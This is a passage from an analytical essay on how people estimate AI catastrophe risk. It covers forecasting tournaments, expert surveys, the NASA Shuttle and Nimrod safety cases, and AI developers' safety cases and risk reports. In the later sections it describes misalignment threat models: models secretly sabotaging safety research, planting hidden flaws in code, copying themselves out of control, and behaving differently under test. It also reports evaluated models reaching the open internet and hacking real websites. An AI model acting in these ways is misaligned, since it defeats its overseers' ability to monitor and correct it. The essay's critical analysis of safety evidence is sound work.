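The difference is partly due to how clear the evidence was. The orchard stayed on the screen, and card players usually knew the proportions in the pack. Engelmann's striped patch vanished almost at once, which made it easier to believe the more comfortable answer.

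Whether people can control the outcome also matters. In the orchard, underestimating the risk could lead to a child's death, while the people waiting for a shock could lose only a prize for accuracy by underestimating theirs. But control cannot explain everything, because fear of losing £5 raised estimates in a game that nobody could influence.

How researchers asked the question explains some of the rest. Engelmann's participants chose between two answers, as the card players did when they made predictions. But in the first experiment they also stated how confident they were, under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty, and their confidence shifted about as much as their choices.

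Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe resembles both kinds of experiment. Estimates might be too low because the evidence is ambiguous and the forecaster cannot personally prevent the outcome. They might be too high because governments could act on the number and an underestimate could be much worse than an overestimate. Citing Engelmann to call AI sceptics complacent, or the orchard experiment to call worried people alarmist, therefore shows nothing about a particular forecaster.

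The experiments also provide little evidence about very small probabilities. A shift of four percentage points hardly matters to an estimate of 50%, but it would raise an estimate of 0.4% more than tenfold. The shift may not be the same size at such low probabilities.

### Ignoring the probability

Fear can also affect decisions without changing a probability estimate. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is.

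One of his examples is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. The participants knew the probabilities, so those who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock gave the probability little weight but had not necessarily misjudged the danger.

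A person who demands strict AI laws may have a low estimate of the risk, or no estimate at all. High stakes can justify such laws even at a low probability. If the person would demand exactly the same laws after the risk fell a thousandfold, that is a sign of neglecting probability.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison of AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

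The forecasts behind these figures closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also depended on how powerful the forecasters expected AI to become. In a survey after the tournament, the median estimate among the superforecasters who replied rose from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed human-level AI would exist by 2070.

Many of the written reasons for low estimates assume that people will respond to the danger. One team's summary includes the claim that "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI", and another's includes the claim that most people "will be rather motivated to find ingenious ways to stay alive". Several forecasters expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous. One team warned of "a tendency to under-forecast 'defense'", which is close to Schubert's idea of sleepwalk bias. On the other side, forecasters wrote that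 people might dismiss the threat because it sounds strange, or neglect it because car accidents and cancer feel more urgent.

Forecasters hardly ever argued directly from how bad a catastrophe would be to how probable it was. The closest example comes from a participant who later recalled a teammate saying that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. More often, forecasters argued that killing everyone would be very difficult, since some people live in deserts, in remote villages and on small islands. That argument rests on the difficulty of reaching everyone, so it would apply equally to an AI trying to deliver a present to every person on Earth.

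Written reasons may not reveal everything that influenced a forecast. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others did not want to exceed a well-known pessimist's estimate of 10% and look even crazier. Fear of embarrassment could lower estimates even without wishful thinking.

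The wording of a question can change people's estimates by far more than the effects found in the laboratory experiments. When the institute asked members of the public about the total risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of probabilities.

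The superforecasters in the tournament also seem to have let the severity of an AI catastrophe affect how they would spend money without raising their estimates of its probability to match. They thought extinction from AI unlikely, but they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Why discussion did not close the gap

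In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

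The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute identified four main sources of disagreement:

1. How long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field.
2. How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
3. Whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI.
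4. How well society will respond to the danger.

The fourth disagreement is the prevention argument, but it cannot account for the whole gap. Suppose both groups thought the danger was 20% without any response. To reach 0.12%, the sceptics would need to believe that a response would remove 99.4% of the danger. If the worried group's 20% already allows for some response, the sceptics would need to believe that it would remove even more. If they expected a response to remove 80%, their estimate would be 4%, and the other three disagreements would have to explain the remaining difference of more than thirtyfold.

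Timing seems to matter a lot. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that at least one of several severe outcomes would occur within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being.

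That agreement counts against the idea that the sceptics could not bear to consider a terrible outcome, but does not refute it, because a disaster in 2450 threatens nobody they know. The institute leaves open how much of the disagreement came from explicit arguments, from general views of the world that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

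*Why They Disagree* (2025) used several language models to analyse the reasoning in public debates about two kinds of AI risk. It found that the two sides disagreed little over moral values and more over how limited human rationality is, which bears on whether people will understand a danger in time and respond sensibly. If so, arguing about how terrible extinction would be is unlikely to change many minds, since both sides already agree that it would be terrible.

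### How the forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that result and three other tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

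That is weak evidence that the experts were right about extinction too. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate when the institute included questions on other subjects. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected.

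The superforecasters' errors about AI still weaken any low estimate that relied on slow progress, but not one that relied on the difficulty of killing everyone or on confidence that people would respond well.

Forecasters of both kinds were too optimistic about clean technology. They expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the machines did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. This looks like wishful thinking, but the forecasters may just have trusted ambitious plans. To distinguish these explanations, the institute would have needed a comparison group with the same information and no wish for the technology to succeed.

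### Later estimates and what they measure

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

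*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons.

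This figure and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 measure very different outcomes, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts had become vastly more worried, though some may have. In the 2025 study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005), or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. Even the tournament's separate question about an AI catastrophe short of extinction required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, and superforecasters gave that a 2.13% chance by 2100.

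The 2025 study also reports averages, while the tournament reported medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the median is 2% but the average is 9.8%. The researchers say their figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Most importantly for the prevention argument, the 18 risks come from the study's business-as-usual scenario, which assumes no new safeguards, so the figures are conditional forecasts. The point that people will respond is a fair objection to quoting the 21.5% as an unconditional prediction, but it does not show that the experts were wrong.

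When the experts assumed practical safeguards, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

To combine the two scenarios into one forecast, a reader has to supply the probability that governments and companies will adopt the safeguards. Two readers could therefore accept every figure in the study and still disagree about the overall risk.

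## Whether safety documents treat a requirement as a finding

Forecasters can keep their reasons private, but organisations that run dangerous machines often have to write down why they think the machines are safe. A reader can then check whether the writers gave a reason for moving from "this must not happen" to "this will not happen".

### A crew on board

The clearest example comes from NASA, which planned in the 1980s to launch space probes from the Shuttle with plutonium power supplies on board. It needed to know how likely a launch was to fail and scatter the plutonium. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, looked up the record of solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's two boosters and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25.

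A NASA study of February 1985 discounted this record because the earlier rockets had carried nobody. Since the Shuttle had a crew, the study said, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Richard Feynman came across the sentence while investigating the loss of *Challenger*, and in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* he asked whether it meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

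If the claim meant "ought to be", it stated a goal that everyone shared, and that was no reason to ignore Ullian's figures. If it meant "is", it needed an explanation of how having people on board makes a booster less likely to fail. A crew's presence can only change how carefully engineers build and inspect the rocket, not how the fuel burns.

Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for a mature rocket, and that special care over parts and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. He doubted that the technology of the day could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

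| Source of the figure | Risk of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's later reconstruction, for the early flights | About 1 in 10 |
| Actual losses over the whole programme | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

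The reconstruction comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to estimate the risk of the early ones. The estimate may be somewhat high, since the Shuttle completed its first 24 flights safely, and at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight it had only an 8% chance of doing so. It also relies on knowledge from the two accidents, which nobody had in 1985. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that a detailed analysis just before *Challenger*'s last flight would have found about a fifth of the true risk, or about 1 in 50. That is still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

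NASA's best defence is the prevention argument, that crewed spacecraft receive more care, and there is some evidence for it. Benjamin and colleagues compared the Shuttle with the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which they treat as uncrewed. In their fitted curves, the risks engineers knew about halved roughly every 115 flights on the Shuttle, but only every 770 flights on the Soviet rockets. They suggest that NASA gave those risks a higher priority because people were on board.

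Care made much less difference to the risks that engineers had missed or underestimated. Total risk, which came mostly from such problems in the early years, halved after about 40 flights on every rocket studied, crewed or not. Engineers fixed each problem after it appeared. A crew gives them a strong reason to fix known faults but doesn't reveal the ones they have missed.

The study could have supported its figure by sorting the 121 failures by cause, listing what NASA did differently for each, and testing how often the extra work caught the fault. If that work caught 90% of faults, the failure rate would fall from 1 in 25 to 1 in 250. To reach 1 in 100,000, it would have had to prevent all but one in every 4,000 failures. The Shuttle's own record could not support the figure, because 15 flights without a loss by February 1985 gave 95% confidence only that the risk per flight was below about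 18%.

Managers nevertheless took comfort from successful flights. On one of them, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster joint to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In tests, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". A seal failure later destroyed *Challenger*. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

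### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a hot-air duct. About a year earlier, BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod that should have dealt with that danger.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published an official review in 2009. He found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". In his view, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined the work. The aircraft had flown successfully for some 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork.

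The people on the project relied on the Nimrod's flying record, and none of them seems to have argued that a crash would be too terrible to happen. A flying record is real evidence as long as the aircraft and its use stay the same. But the Nimrod was ageing, and the Royal Air Force had permanently fitted it for in-flight refuelling only in 1989, so many of the successful flights came before that. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which was a recent warning.

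NASA's writers reasoned from the presence of a crew and the Nimrod team from a long record, but both had decided that their craft was safe before they examined the hazards. An open hazard should make the people writing a safety case less sure that the aircraft is safe. If they are already certain, they will treat it as unfinished paperwork. A reviewer can check for this fault by asking what finding would have led the organisation to ground the aircraft.

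### How a safety case for AI begins

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early and influential guide by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, brought this kind of document to advanced AI. It tells developers to describe the AI system and where it will run, and then to name unacceptable outcomes. The developers next divide the system into parts, work out how each part could contribute to one of those outcomes, and argue that none of them will, alone or together.

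Developers are right to use severity at the start, to decide which outcomes they have to address. If one outcome is that the model copies itself to computers outside the company, they have to show that the model could not find its own files, could not get them past the company's network controls, or would not try. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the harm the copying would do doesn't affect how strong that evidence is.

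Clymer and his co-authors sort the possible arguments that a system is safe into four kinds. Developers may argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The authors do not include the argument that a catastrophe is too bad to happen.

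Developers then began to publish such documents about their own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic produced the report as practice for duties that its own policy might later impose, and published it with an internal review and one from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

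These documents are still less exact than an aircraft maker's proof that a failure is extremely improbable. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. The companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or taught it to do well on the tests.

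### Policies used as premises

Most leading developers also have a policy on when they will hold a model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they took adequate precautions. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

A company can't measure a model's risk directly. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable and use this to choose a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would then depend mainly on capabilities, which are easier to measure. For example, a company might decide that a model needs tighter security once it can guide a novice through making a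 biological weapon, then choose a test for that ability and the score that counts as passing.

A low score is therefore evidence of low risk only if the test measures the right ability and the company has put the threshold in the right place. But a reader who sees only the policy may be tempted by a shortcut:

1. Our policy forbids us to release a model whose risk is above the threshold.
2. We released this model.
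3. Therefore its risk is below the threshold.

The conclusion follows only if the company always keeps to its policy and never misjudges a model. Both are claims about how the company behaves, which the policy itself can't establish.

A developer that released a model because it judged the risk to be low would be reasoning in a circle if it then counted the release as a further reason for that judgement. An outsider can treat the release as some evidence that the risk is low, because it suggests that the developer thinks so. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of developer.

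Suppose that 20% of new models are above the threshold. A careful developer tests well and releases 95% of the safe models but only 5% of the dangerous ones. If it releases a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95),

or about 1.3%. A careless developer has the same written policy but releases everything, so the chance stays at 20%. An outsider who thinks the developer is equally likely to be either kind should put the chance at about 12% after seeing the release. If the outsider can read the test results and check how the developer obtained them, the fact of the release adds little or nothing.

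A rule can also fail in practice without anyone deciding to break it. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The lapse may not have helped anyone build a weapon, and Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report. But anyone who inferred from the rule that the filters covered all traffic would have been wrong during those eleven months.

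### When a kept promise is evidence

A commitment is evidence of what a company intends, or at least of what it wants others to expect. A record of keeping the commitment can make it evidence of what the company will do, but not every record is informative. For example, if no model has ever come near a threshold, a company that intends to respect the threshold will have behaved the same way as one that intends to ignore it.

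Even a long run of releases can count against a company. The careful developer in the example releases 77% of its models, so it would release ten in a row only about 7% of the time, while the careless developer would always do so. If outsiders had good reason to think that a fifth of the models were dangerous, ten releases in a row should make them suspect that the policy has no effect.

Refusals that hurt a company's competitive position are the most informative. Amodei lists several in a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. He also says the company's biological filters block so much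 legitimate work that competitors advertise their own as more permissive.

Amodei concedes that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. But a company that cared only about sales would have been less likely to make these decisions, so they are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic can tell which models are dangerous, since a company could keep every promise and still release a catastrophic model by mistake.

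A record also loses value if the company can rewrite the promise. The critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how Anthropic develops and releases models, dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommends reading the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

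In August 2026 Anthropic also announced new wording for two of its thresholds. The biological weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, any leading developer would change the threshold or find another way around it. But he doesn't think the policies are worthless, because he also expects developers to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it hadn't technically crossed a threshold.

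Feynman found a similar change in the certification of the Shuttle's main engines. Under the usual aviation rule, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, officials proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. They argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman allowed that this might be true, but he asked how well anyone knew it.

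Developers will sometimes have good reasons to relax a threshold, since they set thresholds for models that don't exist yet. But a model that passes under the new wording has not met the old standard, and outsiders can't count the pass as another kept promise. It helps if the company announces the change before it knows how its next model will score.

### What supports Anthropic's low estimate

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest recent example of a developer defending its own estimate. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger one called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of that summer's cybersecurity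 incidents.

Misalignment here means roughly that a model reasons or acts in ways that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic considers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly do poor work on safety research, plant hidden flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic estimates the risk from each kind of misalignment by multiplying its likelihood, the harm it would be expected to do, and the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Severity is a separate factor in this calculation, and greater severity raises the result. Anthropic argues that the total is low by making eight claims, which are based on four main grounds.

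| Ground | Example of a claim | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight in secret | Models do poorly when testers ask them to reason or act without leaving traces |
| Observed behaviour | Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments and tests of the current models |
| Safeguards | Harm from known misalignment is likely to be prevented | A model would need several attempts, and monitors would probably catch one |
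| Motives | The risk that someone deliberately misaligns a model is low | It would be hard to hide, and few people would want to |

The fourth ground is the closest to an argument from consequences, because the harm people would do may be part of why they lack a motive. But Anthropic also cites difficulty, and others can check both reasons by asking who has access to the training process and what they might gain. The company also describes how it reviews a model before using it internally, though the existence of that review is not one of its eight claims.

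Much of the argument depends on the claim about evading oversight. Anthropic has not seen its models pursue a dangerous plan in secret and takes this as a sign that they have no such plans, but this is good evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed one. Anthropic accepts that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail too. Adding more claims that depend on this one would not strengthen the argument, just as more arguments for a collider's safety would not help if they all rested on the same mistaken theory.

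Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. He points out that during its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. The models were not hiding, so the episode is poor evidence that they can deliberately evade a monitor, but it is better evidence that Anthropic could have the relevant records and not look at them.

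A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, so they observe it in more limited settings. In one study, OpenAI found that models prone to thinking about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI's tests therefore help to rank models, but a score doesn't directly give the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

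In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not redact anything. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

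The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They agree with the company's rating but trust only part of the argument for it.

This affects how long the conclusion will hold. Good safeguards might carry over to the next model, but the current model's limited capability may not, because Anthropic is working to remove those limits. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's own researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. If limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, developers need to make the case again for every stronger model.

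METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, although it found some of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on people having used the model for several weeks without a serious incident. Even the Nimrod's 30-year record did not reveal a fatal flaw. A few weeks of use can show that a model doesn't cause frequent, obvious trouble, but is much weaker evidence about whether it misbehaves in rare circumstances.

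Outside reviewers do not always accept the developer's reasoning. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on whether its models could automate AI research and so speed up progress dangerously. METR (2026) judged in May that this section did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A safety document is more credible when the developer may have to change it after criticism.

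In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went a little further, saying it looked to her as if they had (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A model can therefore be above a threshold while its risk is still low, as one would expect if the threshold is meant to give early warning. A badly placed threshold could also leave a dangerous model below it, so evidence that a model is below the threshold is not enough to show that it is safe.

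Anthropic does not argue in its August report that a catastrophe is unlikely because it would be terrible. Neither do METR's reviewers, nor does OpenAI when it explains how it measures alignment. No AI developer appears to have published a safety document that infers a low probability from badness alone. The closest published example is still the 1985 NASA study, and even its writers could have been relying on an unstated argument about care. Readers of AI documents are more likely to take the existence of a policy, a threshold or an intended safeguard as proof that it works.

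### Replacing "must not" with "does not"

Readers need no technical training to tell whether a safety document treats a requirement as a finding. When the document says that something must not happen or cannot be allowed to happen, they can check whether it gives evidence that this does not happen. If it gives none, the statement is only a requirement.

| Requirement | Evidence that would support "does not" | What people found |
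|---|---|---|
| A crewed launch must not fail | Failure rates after the extra precautions | NASA's study set the main record aside |
| Models must not help anyone make biological weapons | Logs showing that the filters ran on all traffic, and tests of what they caught | The filters missed one kind of traffic for eleven months |
| Models under test must not reach the open internet | Attempts to connect from inside the test, with a check of the logs | Models had access 141,006 times |
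| The company must not release a model above the threshold | Test results, against a threshold fixed beforehand | METR thinks models may have crossed one threshold |

The evidence has to concern the system as people actually run it. Even if Anthropic had tested its biological filters thoroughly and found that they worked, the result would have had no bearing on conversations that never passed through them. The date also matters, because the August report describes models as they were on 15 July, and the company released newer ones in the following months.

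Some of the evidence will be secret, often because a full account of a company's security would help someone break in. A reader can then ask whether an outsider has seen the evidence and was free to disagree. For its November review, METR had access to extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk were redacted. For those, a reader can replace "must not" only with a statement that METR has seen the evidence, which is stronger support than the company's word but weaker than the evidence itself.
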